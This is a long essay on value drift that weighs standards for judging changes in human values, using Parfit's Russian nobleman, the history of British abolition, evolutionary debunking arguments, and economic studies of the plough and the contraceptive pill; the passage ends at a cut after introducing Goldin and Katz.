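# Value drift and the long-term future: whether changes in human values are a loss

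## What value drift means and the standards for judging it

Value drift is a change over time in what a person, a society or a lineage of agents ultimately cares about. In its neutral sense, the term doesn't imply that the change is bad or random. Human values have changed a great deal over recorded history, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether further change would make the long-term future better, worse or neither. They disagree partly about what causes the changes and partly about the standard for judging them, which people often leave unstated.

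In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described a case of changing values within a single life, usually known as the Russian nobleman. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife's consent can revoke, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she must think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man asking for her consent as his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

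The young man calls his older self "corrupted", but the older man would presumably have his own criticism of the younger, so the word doesn't settle whether the change is a loss or a correction. Parfit also rules out impaired judgement as a reason to ignore the older man. Friends may rightly ignore a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he told them to withhold, because addiction clouds his judgement, but the husband's judgement is clear. A person of sound mind can ordinarily release others from promises they made to him, so the wife can think herself still committed only if the man she promised is, in some sense, gone.

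Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, turned this reasoning around. If the older man is somebody else, then the young man signed away somebody else's inheritance, which he had no right to do. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, perhaps enough to dissolve her side of the promise. And the husband keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, so part of the man she made the promise to survives and can release her from it. Beck's first point also applies to whole societies, since a generation that binds its successors is disposing of things that will belong to them. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, treats a person as a collective of selves with different values, such as the self who prefers to stay child-free and the self who, after adopting, prefers being a parent. On this view, neither the younger nor the older nobleman automatically prevails, and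 the members of the collective have to be weighed against each other.

The story leaves out why the ideals faded, which most people would want to know. Perhaps he spent twenty years among peasants and learned something about land, or perhaps he got used to the income.

### What counts as a change in values

The Effective Altruism Forum is the discussion site of a movement that tries to find, by evidence and argument, the ways of helping others that do the most good. The EA Forum's *Value drift* page defines the term as change in the values of an individual or a community, and adds that such change can be desirable, since people may grow wiser. LessWrong's *Value drift*, from a neighbouring forum on rationality and AI, extends the idea to the goals of AI systems. Neither definition draws the line between a change in ultimate values and the other changes that produce the same conduct. Four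 versions of the nobleman, none of whom has signed anything in advance, bring it out:

- His ultimate values change: at forty-five he no longer minds how the peasants live.
- His beliefs change: he minds as much as ever, but now thinks that small plots without seed or tools would put the peasants in debt within a few years.
- His circumstances change: he would give the land away, but his father mortgaged it and the creditors take it.
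- His behaviour changes: he used to give money to the peasants every year, and now, with the same convictions and the same means, he keeps putting it off.

Only the first is value drift, though all four look much the same from the village. The test is to hold the facts and the opportunities fixed and ask whether he would still rank the possible outcomes as he used to. If he would, something other than his ultimate values has changed.

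Historical cases are harder to sort into changes of belief and changes of value. A reader replying to Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong essay *Value Deathism* gave lending at interest as an example of changed belief, because our ancestors, who condemned it, might have accepted it if they had seen how well loans work in a modern economy. But some of them thought it wrong to profit from a neighbour's need however well the loan turned out, and the modern attitude reflects a different value from theirs.

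### Causes, and a forum question from 2019

In May 2019 Marisa, a student writing an undergraduate thesis on value drift, asked the Effective Altruism Forum, "Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?" (Marisa 2019). Larks, a forum user, replied that the answer depends on how common the different causes of change are. A person's values may change because she notices that two of them conflict and decides, after long thought, which comes first. They may also change because she is hit on the head, because years of propaganda teach her to love a dictator, or because she half-consciously notices that an opinion carries high status and finds it convenient to hold. Larks thought the first cause was rare and suspected that most apparent examples of it were really propaganda or status-seeking, but nobody in the thread had figures.

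Larks's examples cover four causes: learning and argument, random drift, manipulation, and self-interest disguised as conviction. Random drift takes its name from genetics, where a variant can become common just because its carriers happened to have more offspring. Similarly, a custom could survive because the one valley that kept it happened to escape a plague.

The list omits cultural selection, which may matter most over centuries. Values spread when their holders survive, reproduce, win or attract imitators more than other people do. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill on some of the ways this happens: immigrants move into a culture, a trait helps a group thrive in a new environment, or one population grows faster than another. Values can spread in these ways without anyone arguing for them and without being right.

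Hanson has also argued that disguised self-interest is very common. In *More On Evolved Values* he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary for the rest of the mind, embracing values chosen more for the impression they make than for guiding decisions. If he is right, introspection is a poor way to find out why one's values changed, because it relies on that same conscious mind for the answer. The causes also mix. The older nobleman may have grown fond of his income first, and only then looked for economists who advise against giving land away, but their arguments might still be good. Larks's answer requires counting causes, which is hard to do even for one person's life.

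On the same forum, many people used "value drift" more narrowly, to mean losing one's altruism. Darius Meissner, replying to Marisa, applied "value drift" and "lifestyle drift" to changes that remove most of the altruistic value expected of a person's life. He worried that, because people tend to reach their most productive years around their forties, a movement whose members lose interest before then loses most of what they could have done. Critics objected that this usage assumes the change is bad, since everyone who joined the movement had moved away from some earlier set of values and nobody called that drift. The usage also confuses values with membership, since a donor who stops giving because she took a pay cut to work for a charity has changed her behaviour but not her values.

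Another user, kbog, replied more bluntly that drift towards the right values is good and drift away from them is bad. Kbog argued that effective altruists should expect the bad kind because of regression to the mean, in which people who start with unusual values move, on average, back towards ordinary ones. By the same reasoning, drift is good news among people whose values are unusually bad. A later commenter, Mati Roy, objected to the standard kbog was using to judge drift, arguing that "better values" is a confused idea because states of affairs are good or bad only according to some set of values.

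### Five standards

At least five measures are in use.

1. Present values: does the future contain what people alive now care about?
2. Reflective endorsement: would people approve of the change after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully?
3. Moral truth: does the change bring people closer to moral claims that are true whatever anyone thinks of them?
4. Adaptive success: do the holders of the new values survive, reproduce and spread?
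5. The successors' own approval: are the people who hold the new values content with them?

A change can be good by the standard of present values, because people have wishes about their own wishes. Parfit imagines hypnosis that removes his laziness, his untidiness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and the memories of a wretched life, and he counts the result as a gain even though much of his old psychology has gone. He would regret losing the people he now loves or the aims he now strongly holds, because he cares about them now. Present values can even include a wish to be corrected. One reader of *Value Deathism* wanted future decisions to rest with people who had seen what the future was like, and said that this was already part of his values. For someone like that, the first two standards differ little.

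The third standard depends on whether moral realism is true, which philosophers have long disputed. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, roughly as claims about the age of the Earth are. Anti-realists deny this. If realism is right, a whole civilisation can be mistaken about what matters, and a change of values can be a discovery or an error, but it doesn't follow that anyone's values are getting closer to the truth. If anti-realism is right, there is no such truth to get closer to, so the third standard can't be used to judge changes in values. An anti-realist can still think some changes are better than others, judging them by what she values or would value on reflection.

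The fourth standard is in tension with the third. Hanson, in *On Evolved Values* (2021), argues that natural selection favours creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants relative to their rivals. An animal can behave this way without thinking about descendants, by liking ripe fruit and being fiercely attached to its young. But there is no obvious reason why selection for descendants would also favour moral insight. Philosophers call arguments of this kind evolutionary debunking arguments. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* describes them as claiming that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that shows those values to be epistemically defective. Anyone who accepts such an argument can hardly treat the spread of a value as evidence that it is correct. They also have reason to doubt present values, which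 came out of the same process.

An invented example shows how the five differ. Suppose people in a country value privacy for its own sake. They would not want their letters read even by someone who would never use or repeat what they said. Over a century, this value disappears. Insurers charge less to households that share their records. Towns that pool everyone's medical and location data catch epidemics early, and they grow as families move there. Nobody is forced to change, and by the fourth generation people are happy and find a closed door slightly rude.

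Judged by present values, something has been lost. Better health counts in the change's favor, but the great-grandchildren's contentment does not replace privacy for people who wanted privacy as well as contentment.

On reflection, people might endorse only part of the change. Much of their attachment to privacy comes from fear of blackmail, gossip and the police, and they might give up that part if they learned that these dangers had vanished from the open towns. But they might still want to choose whom they confide in, since telling a friend a secret means little when the whole town already knows it. In that case, only open medical records would meet the standard of reflective endorsement.

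Judged by moral truth, the change could be a loss or a gain. If people have a right to a private life whether or not they want one, the country has suffered a wrong that nobody living there can see. But dropping a value can also be progress. Buchanan and Powell, in *De-Moralization and the Evolution of Invalid Moral Norms*, count release from surplus moral constraints as an important type of moral progress, at least for anyone who values liberty. Shame about illness or debt might be such a constraint. Privacy as a whole fits less well, because it mostly restrains other people and gives the person who has it more freedom.

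The change is a gain by the standard of adaptive success, because the open towns grew. It would be a loss if constant exposure made everyone cautious, invention dwindled and less open neighbours overtook the towns. Under this standard, rights and feelings matter only if they affect growth.

The successors approve without reservation, but they would approve just as fully if a government had drilled the indifference into their grandparents at school. The fifth standard's chief weakness is that sufficiently thorough manipulation passes it.

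### The loss view and the selection view

These standards lead to two broad positions. The loss view holds that the future is worse to the extent that other values replace ours, even if our successors are content. Nesov's *Value Deathism* is one of the most direct statements of this view. Nesov argues that if future agents have different values, they will shape the future by those values, and it will be far less good than it could have been. A slow change is easier to accept than a sudden one, but the end state can be the same. He was answering Hanson, who had called it "ok (if not ideal)" for descendants' values to deviate from ours as ours have from our ancestors', and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had observed that human values have always evolved. The title compares them to people who believe death is unavoidable and persuade themselves that it is desirable. Nesov insists that whether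 a change in values is a loss is a separate question from whether anyone can prevent it.

His readers pointed out that the phrase "our values" is ambiguous. It might mean the values of modern, educated Westerners, or a core common to every civilisation so far, such as gratitude to someone who has just saved your life. Hanson and Goertzel seem to have meant the first, and could calmly accept losing much of it. Losing the common core would be harder to accept. A given difference in values may also matter more as the power to act on it grows. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of pleasure and the satisfaction of preferences. Today a life rich in one is usually rich in the other, but a life engineered for pleasure alone might end as undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

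The selection view treats value change as one more evolutionary process. Some people who hold it only describe how values come and go. Others treat continued adaptation as the goal and judge value change by whether it keeps producing what survives and adapts. They can be as alarmed as anyone on the loss view. Hanson, for example, later complained of what he calls cultural drift, in which selection among cultures has become too weak to weed out harmful norms. Early on, he also cared which values survived. In *Evolved Preferences*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1997) wrote that a rich future civilisation run by people like us might be glorious because they would value what we value, and then asked whether evolutionary pressure would leave descendants who did.

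The strongest argument on the selection side is historical. Present values won out in earlier rounds of selection, and people in each round could have called the next one a loss. Those who make this argument see no reason for the process to stop with us, or to end in lock-in, a state in which one set of values persists for a very long time and nobody can change it. A defender of the loss view can accept this history and reply that it concerns where values came from. A parent who learns that selection produced her love for her children has no new reason to stop loving them, or to be content with a future in which nobody loves theirs. This reply is sound within its limits, but the nobleman's older self can also use it to defend whatever he cares about now.

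## The abolition of slavery as a test of moral progress

Hardly anyone now thinks the abolition of slavery was a loss, so any view about changing values has to account for it. Most societies in recorded history accepted slavery, and their moral authorities often defended it. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law freeing the slaves in its colonies. Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850 and Cuba in 1867, and today slavery is illegal in every country.

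Abolition was a disaster by the planters' values, and a planter could have taken the loss view of it. For the people he owned, it was a gain by values they already held. It is harder to explain why millions of people who were neither planters nor slaves came to find intolerable something their grandparents had put up with. If they had understood something better, abolition is good evidence that values can improve through argument. It is much weaker evidence if slavery had stopped being profitable, or if a few campaigners got lucky.

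### Economic interest

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that slavery on the sugar islands was already declining and that ending it helped British capitalism progress. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that British slavery was still profitable when Parliament turned against it. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape side with Drescher in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) and call Williams's thesis discredited.

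The trade figures they cite are hard to reconcile with a dying industry. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. West Indian sugar was worth about 4 per cent of Britain's national income. In the 35 years after Britain left the slave trade, sugar production in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

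Self-interest explains Denmark's abolition of the slave trade better than Britain's. Denmark decided to give up its trade before Britain did, and the minister behind the decision was both a reformer and the largest slave owner in the Danish West Indies. The trade hardly mattered to the Danish economy, and the forts in Africa were expensive. The government also expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then put pressure on smaller countries. But that calculation only makes sense for a country that expects pressure from a stronger one, so it doesn't explain why Britain, the stronger country, abolished its own trade.

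### What Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape call a state's moral action costly only if it harms the material interests of the state's citizens on balance, many or most of them can see that it has costs, and its strongest supporters bear some of those costs. To test whether Britain's campaign qualified, they estimated eight kinds of loss from 1808 to 1867 and expressed each as an average yearly share of national income.

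| Loss to Britain, 1808–67 | Per cent of national income |
|---|---|
| The slave trade itself, including goods supplied to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
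| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05 |

They give the total as 1.78 per cent, although the eight items add up to 1.95. The difference equals the entry for West African exports, so perhaps the slave-trade entry already includes it. Either way, most of the total is income that Britain would have earned if it had gone on trading in slaves and buying what they grew. Nobody can observe that income, so the estimate depends on a guess about how the trade would have grown. The government's actual spending on patrols, courts, diplomacy and compensation comes to about 0.14 per cent.

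Forgone profits count in full in Kaufmann and Pape's test of whether Britain acted out of material interest, though one could fairly object that giving up the profits of a crime isn't a moral sacrifice. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 per cent of national product between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease.

More than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol at the peak, around 1850, according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but on their own they reduced the trade only modestly. The large fall came when Brazil outlawed slave imports in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80 per cent of the Atlantic trade, because they count Brazil's and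 Cuba's decisions as the result of British coercion.

Britons knew that abolition cost them money. The 769 Sheffield cutlers who petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 said they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners, which was expected to require a 4 per cent rise in taxes for ten years. Duties that protected free-grown sugar then cost consumers at least £5 million a year until 1846.

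### Moral argument

Making sacrifices for a policy doesn't show that it rests on moral insight, since people have also made great sacrifices for religious wars. But arguments about slavery did change in the eighteenth century. One old defence held that slaves were captives from a just war, whose captors had spared their lives and could therefore keep them. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes how critics came to treat this defence as a convenient fiction. Strong feeling also became more respectable, which helped a campaign that relied on showing people the hold of a slave ship. In 1791–92 abolitionists sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of Britain's adult men.

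But disapproval was much older than the campaign. Most Britons thought slavery immoral by the middle of the century, but almost nobody organised against it until the early 1780s. Brown thinks this gap between holding a value and acting on it is normal. He compares slavery to meat, which he thinks people keep eating although they know it involves cruelty. If he is right, the change in the 1780s was partly a change in behaviour. Many Britons had been like the version of Parfit's nobleman who keeps his convictions but keeps putting off the gift, until something made them act.

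Religion was a large part of what motivated the campaign's core supporters. They were mostly Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, and many believed that God punishes whole nations for their sins. They saw the loss of the American colonies as the start of that punishment. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen explained the war with France in the same way, telling readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the source of God's wrath. Dissenters also saw the planters, who persecuted their missionaries, as allies of the aristocracy and the established church, which excluded Dissenters from universities and public office in Britain. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the movement owed more to the Dissenters' wish to reform England than to a belief in the equal worth of all people. Brown adds that almost every abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered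 at least as much, that nearly all believed in racial inferiority, and that none really asked enslaved people what they wanted.

This complicates the claim that moral argument ended slavery. Most people who now approve of abolition don't believe that God sent Napoleon to punish England for its slave-grown sugar. If that belief was a major cause of abolition, Britain reached a good conclusion partly through bad reasoning, and the same reasoning could have led it to persecute heretics. But the fear of punishment presupposed that slavery was a sin, so it better explains why people thought the matter urgent than why they thought slavery wrong.

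### A campaign that might not have happened

Brown attributes much of the abolition movement's timing to the American Revolution. Before it, slavery benefited nearly everyone in the British Empire except the slaves, and people had little reason to bring it up. Once the two sides quarrelled, American patriots blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters, which made slavery a political issue. Quakers, who had been giving up slaveholding to keep their own community pure, took the cause to the public. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, was about 24 and looking for a way to make his name.

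Luck also played a part in Parliament. Only about thirty members of the House of Commons were committed to abolition out of religious conviction. The French Revolution set them back by more than ten years because it made any reform look like a step towards revolution. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the abolitionists won in 1807 partly because Tories who wanted to look responsive to the public found it easier to give up the slave trade than to widen the vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters and often held the balance between the parties, and Parliament passed emancipation the following year.

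Brown thinks abolition was not inevitable and that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), also treats abolition as a leading example of a moral change that might not have happened. If they are right, abolition was a real gain but is weak evidence of where values are heading, since a civilisation that improves by luck can miss the next improvement.

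Brown overstates Britain's role when he says that no country abolished slavery independently of its example or force. Slaves in Haiti began their revolt in 1791, sixteen years before Britain gave up the slave trade, and revolutionary France abolished slavery soon afterwards, though not permanently. In North America, settler elites from Massachusetts to Virginia had tried to restrict the slave trade even before the Revolution. Because several movements were under way, some form of abolition seems more likely than a story about Clarkson and the Quakers suggests, though when it would have happened and how far it would have spread remain uncertain. The date mattered enormously, because slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850.

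It is clearer how abolition spread than why it began. Britain bribed, pressured and sometimes attacked other countries until they complied. This was cultural selection by force, and the world's strongest navy could have spread a bad norm the same way. The evidence that abolition was adaptive is mixed. Slave-grown sugar was outcompeting free-grown sugar, so abolition didn't win by making its supporters richer, but it had the backing of a country rich and powerful enough to bear the cost.

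### Why approval after the fact proves little

People today are glad of past changes in values, but this does little to show that the changes were good. Defenders of those changes often say it would have been terrible if the ancient Greeks had managed to fix their own values for ever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that almost anyone who comes into existence with some set of values is glad that the process behind them didn't produce people with different ones. He imagines a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible, and who would also be glad that nobody had steered history towards less of it.

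We would therefore expect roughly the same approval of abolition today whether or not it was an improvement. If slavery had survived, free people brought up to approve of it might now be proud that their society had dismissed the Quakers' objections as sentimental. The people they enslaved presumably would not share that pride, which limits the argument, because a generation is rarely unanimous and what is called its approval tends to be the approval of the people whose opinions count.

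Carlsmith proposes asking the earlier generation instead. If Aristotle would be glad that slavery ended once he understood why no one is by nature another person's property, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. This test requires reflective endorsement from the people whose values were replaced, which makes it harder to pass.

We can't test whether Aristotle would have rejected slavery if he had known the facts and thought carefully, but we can say what it would have required. Part of his defence of slavery was the factual claim that some people lacked the capacity to deliberate and were better off under a master. Evidence could have shown him that he was wrong about the people the Greeks enslaved. He might still have believed that a few people's leisure to do philosophy justifies other people's labour. To give up that belief, he would have had to weigh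 freedom and excellence roughly as we do, and careful thought doesn't guarantee that.

The test assumes that people who start from different values and reason well will converge on similar ones. It also assumes that we can tell explaining from persuading. An Aristotle who agreed with us after twenty years in a modern university might have learned something, or he might just have got used to his surroundings, like the nobleman with his income. Carlsmith concedes that which changes of mind count as rational may not be a purely empirical question.

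The historical evidence is mixed. Brown remarks that nearly every moral tradition has described slavery as in some form against nature, which suggests that slavery's defenders already held values that could condemn it. But Aristotle reports this view of slavery in the *Politics* and wasn't persuaded by it. Carlsmith thinks the ancients, on reflection, would be less horrified by modern values than Hanson supposes. Hanson denies that reason had much to do with past changes in values, and if he is right, any agreement Aristotle reached with modern values on reflection would be an accident.

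### Liberal trends and evolved values

A moral realist can say that Aristotle would change his mind about slavery because it really is wrong and people can find this out. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that history supports this view. He uses "liberal" broadly, to mean recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Attitudes have become more liberal in this sense on slavery, war, torture, votes for women, racial segregation and empire. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now.

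Huemer argues that random drift could not produce this pattern, because the changes form one coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every country. Local explanations, such as Lincoln's need to win the American Civil War, would make the end of slavery everywhere else a coincidence. An economic explanation of abolition would make it a coincidence that women got the vote. Huemer instead proposes that people have some capacity to grasp moral truths, as they do mathematical ones, and that over centuries this capacity slowly corrects the biases of culture and biology. He thinks some moral beliefs count as knowledge, but not most.

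The history of abolition weakens one step of this argument. Slavery's end in one country after another isn't much of a coincidence if a single navy was pressing many of them to end it. The other trends could also have shared causes. Schooling, trade, cheap print and the victories of liberal states in major wars might each favour liberal attitudes on many subjects at once. Huemer considers prosperity as an explanation, and answers that the rich and secure aristocrats of the past were not liberal. This is a good point against the idea that comfort makes individuals kind, but it doesn't address explanations that work through whole societies. His case supports the claim that moral change isn't random more strongly than the claim that truth guides it.

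The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives a reason to doubt that truth could guide changes in values. She argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everyone thinks that helping one's children is a reason to do something and that kindness deserves kindness in return. Chimpanzees seem to feel similar pulls. A creature with the opposite tendencies would have attacked its own young and left few descendants, whatever the moral truth was.

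Realists then have to say how these evolved values relate to the moral truths they believe in. If the two are unrelated, a match would be a remarkable coincidence. If they are related, presumably grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive. Street rejects this as bad science, since selection for behaviour that led to more offspring explains the same values without assuming any moral truths.

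Dale and Saad illustrate how such arguments work with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns that she was given the pill loses her reason for holding the belief, but she hasn't learned that it is false. Street concludes that realism is wrong, not that people know nothing about value. On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on what that person's own values would be after full reflection. A slaveholder can still be mistaken on this view if his other values would condemn slavery once he thought it through. If they would not, he is making no mistake, and a realist will object to the view for this reason.

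Huemer's reply to evolutionary arguments is that liberal values don't look like adaptations:

- If they had always helped people to reproduce, they should have appeared long before recorded history.
- If they never helped, selection can't explain them, and evolution discredits only the illiberal values they replaced.
- If they have recently begun to help, then racists, for example, should have started having fewer children than other people in the 1960s, and there is no reason to think they did.

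Other philosophers use evolution just as selectively. Dale and Saad cite de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who argue that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not impartial benevolence. Abolition is a good example for their argument because it meant paying to help strangers on another continent, which natural selection gives little reason to expect.

Street can accept that selection didn't produce abolitionism directly, because she allows a role for culture and for rational reflection. But she objects that people criticise one value by appealing to others, so if selection shaped all of them, reflection won't remove its influence. A Quaker who extended fair dealing and family feeling to Africans was still relying on values that selection may have shaped. Huemer needs some moral intuitions that selection didn't shape, and his comparison with mathematics shows only that such intuitions are possible.

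Other replies challenge the dilemma itself. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that evolved attitudes track moral facts are all flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers what follows if a normative claim, such as the claim that pain is bad, is true and what follows if it is false. If it is true, creatures that evolved to avoid pain have ended up with a correct value, even though selection did not favor values for being correct. If it is false, our values are badly wrong, and a realist can admit it. Skarsaune argues that in either case the dilemma adds nothing to the worries about knowledge that realists already had. This may be so, but it won't reassure someone who wanted to know which case we are in.

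A handout for a Harvard philosophy seminar, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out another common response to Street's argument. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. If Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it should also defeat realism about reasons for belief. But many philosophers find it absurd that what we ought to believe depends on our attitudes. This response implies that Street's argument is flawed but doesn't show where, so anyone who accepts it still has to find the flaw.

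### Whether values are converging now

Huemer's theory predicts that if liberal values are roughly correct, societies should slowly converge on them, much as views about the origin of the Earth have converged. Ancient societies disagreed about that question, but astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela now agree.

The World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples of people around the world since 1981, offers a partial check. Forty of its questions about values appear in every round, and 76 countries have taken part more than once, with about 406,000 respondents between them. Between 1981 and 2022, the spread of countries' average answers grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom, and more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable.

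Values diverged mainly because rich Western countries moved quickly in a liberal direction while much of Asia and Africa stayed where it was. Growing wealth didn't have the same effect everywhere. Income per person in Canada and Hong Kong doubled over the same two decades, from about $25,000 to about $50,000, and acceptance of homosexuality rose in both, but the gap in acceptance between them widened by half. Neighbouring countries have become more alike. The divergence has also slowed. Among 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no clear change after that.

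Huemer writes that it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism, but attitudes to obedience in Pakistan seem to have done so. The share of respondents there who named obedience as an important quality in children rose from 32 per cent to 49 per cent. In Australia, it fell from 39 per cent when the survey first reached the country to 18 per cent in the latest round. A defender of Huemer could say that some countries are changing first and the others will follow, and that forty years is a short time to judge a trend he measures in centuries and millennia. Even this doesn't fit some of the answers, such as Pakistan's on obedience, which moved in the opposite direction.

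Agreement can also break down within a country. Responses to the American National Election Studies show that the US public became more polarised on political issues between 1988 and 2024, mainly because opposing groups moved apart between 2008 and 2020. Some philosophers expect convergence only once advanced AI has helped people to reason about values, which no survey of the past forty years can test. The 40 questions also do not cover slavery, which governments once widely accepted and have now universally banned by law. Abolition may therefore be a poor guide to how other moral disagreements will end, particularly those in which no great power is willing to spend sixty years forcing change.

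## How the plough and the contraceptive pill changed moral attitudes

Abolitionists campaigned with arguments, petitions and warships, but many other changes in values had no campaign behind them. People adopted a technology because it saved labour or prevented pregnancy, and it changed how they lived and eventually what they considered proper. Economists have studied two such cases in detail. The plough seems to have made people less accepting of women working outside the home, and the contraceptive pill made sex before marriage less risky and perhaps less shameful.

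### The plough

Around 2000, the World Values Survey asked people whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. In Iceland 3.6 per cent agreed, and in Egypt 99.6 per cent. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) traced part of such differences to how people's ancestors farmed.

They were testing an idea from the economist Ester Boserup. Someone using a hoe can stop and start again, and can keep a child nearby. A plough takes a strong grip and upper body to pull it or control the animal pulling it, and it is dangerous around small children. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did. So where people ploughed, men tended to work the fields while women worked in the home, and Boserup thought people came to see this arrangement as natural.

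The Ethnographic Atlas, a database on how 1,265 ethnic groups lived before industrialisation, records whether 1,156 of them used the plough, and 159 did. Women in those groups did much less of the farming. On a scale from 1, where only men farm, to 5, where only women do, ploughing groups scored almost a point lower than similar groups without the plough. To estimate what share of each country's people today have ancestors who ploughed, Alesina and colleagues matched 7,612 living languages to the groups in the Atlas and combined a map of the languages with population data.

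Countries where everyone's ancestors ploughed have a smaller share of women in work today than countries where nobody's did, by about 12 percentage points after adjusting for income and other differences. They also have fewer women who own firms or sit in parliament. But the plough explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in women's employment among countries, and it can't explain differences within Western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors ploughed.

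The comparison between countries could mislead if societies that already kept women at home were quicker to adopt the plough. Alesina and colleagues therefore looked at which crops the ancestral land could grow. Ploughing helps most with crops such as wheat, barley and rye, which need a lot of ground prepared quickly, and least with crops such as millet and sorghum. Fewer women work today where ancestral land suited wheat, barley and rye, which fits Boserup's idea. But more women work where it suited millet and sorghum, even though such land has little connection with whether people ploughed. Crops or soils probably also affected women's work in some other way, so the size of the plough's own effect is uncertain.

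Between districts of the same country, the gap in attitudes to women's right to jobs is about half as large as between countries and only marginally significant, and the gap in women's employment disappears. Alesina and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they had to guess each person's ancestry from where that person lived. In eight countries whose censuses recorded ethnicity, women from ploughing groups were about 4 percentage points less likely to work than other women in the same district.

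### A norm without its plough

Ancient farming could have shaped modern behaviour through attitudes, but a country could also have inherited laws and industries that keep women at home, whatever its people now believe. Comparing the children of immigrants helps to separate these explanations. A woman born in Ohio to Egyptian parents faces the same laws and employers as one born there to Rwandan parents, but their families may have brought different ideas about women's work.

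| Effect of having ancestors who all ploughed, in percentage points | Whole populations | Children of immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the labour force | −12.4 | −4.3 to −6.2 (United States) |
| People who say men have more right to scarce jobs | +19.3 | +7.0 to +9.4 (Europe) |

On these figures, beliefs passed down in families account for roughly 35 to 50 per cent of the plough's effect. Married women in the United States were also 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points less likely to work if their husband's parents came from a ploughing country. These estimates call for some caution, because emigrants aren't typical of the countries they leave, and those who settle among compatriots may recreate some of their old surroundings. The European effect is also about half as large without an adjustment for income in the country of origin.

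Hardly any of these people plough. Alesina and colleagues explain why the norm survives by treating moral beliefs as rules of thumb, which save people the effort of working out what to do in each new situation. People save this effort by applying a rule without checking whether it still fits. They experience it as a gut feeling about what is proper, and they need not know that it ever had a purpose. Laws can also sustain the norm. A society that thinks women belong at home may deny them property, which makes staying at home the sensible choice.

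Values can therefore outlast the conditions that produced them by many generations, but they can also change quickly. In the United States, a country settled largely by descendants of Europeans who farmed with the plough, the share of women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25 per cent in 1950 to 46 per cent in 1970.

### The pill

US regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. By 1965, 41 per cent of married women under 30 who used contraception were taking it. Most unmarried women under 21 could not legally get it without a parent's consent, though some persuaded doctors that they were engaged. An unmarried woman of 18 could get it without that consent in nine states in 1969 and in thirty in 1971.

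The Vietnam War had strengthened the case for treating 18-year-olds as adults, and states lowered the age of majority or widened minors' rights. These changes had little to do with contraception, but they gave young women access to the pill. Because the states acted at different times, Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, could compare women born in the same year who had gained access at different ages.

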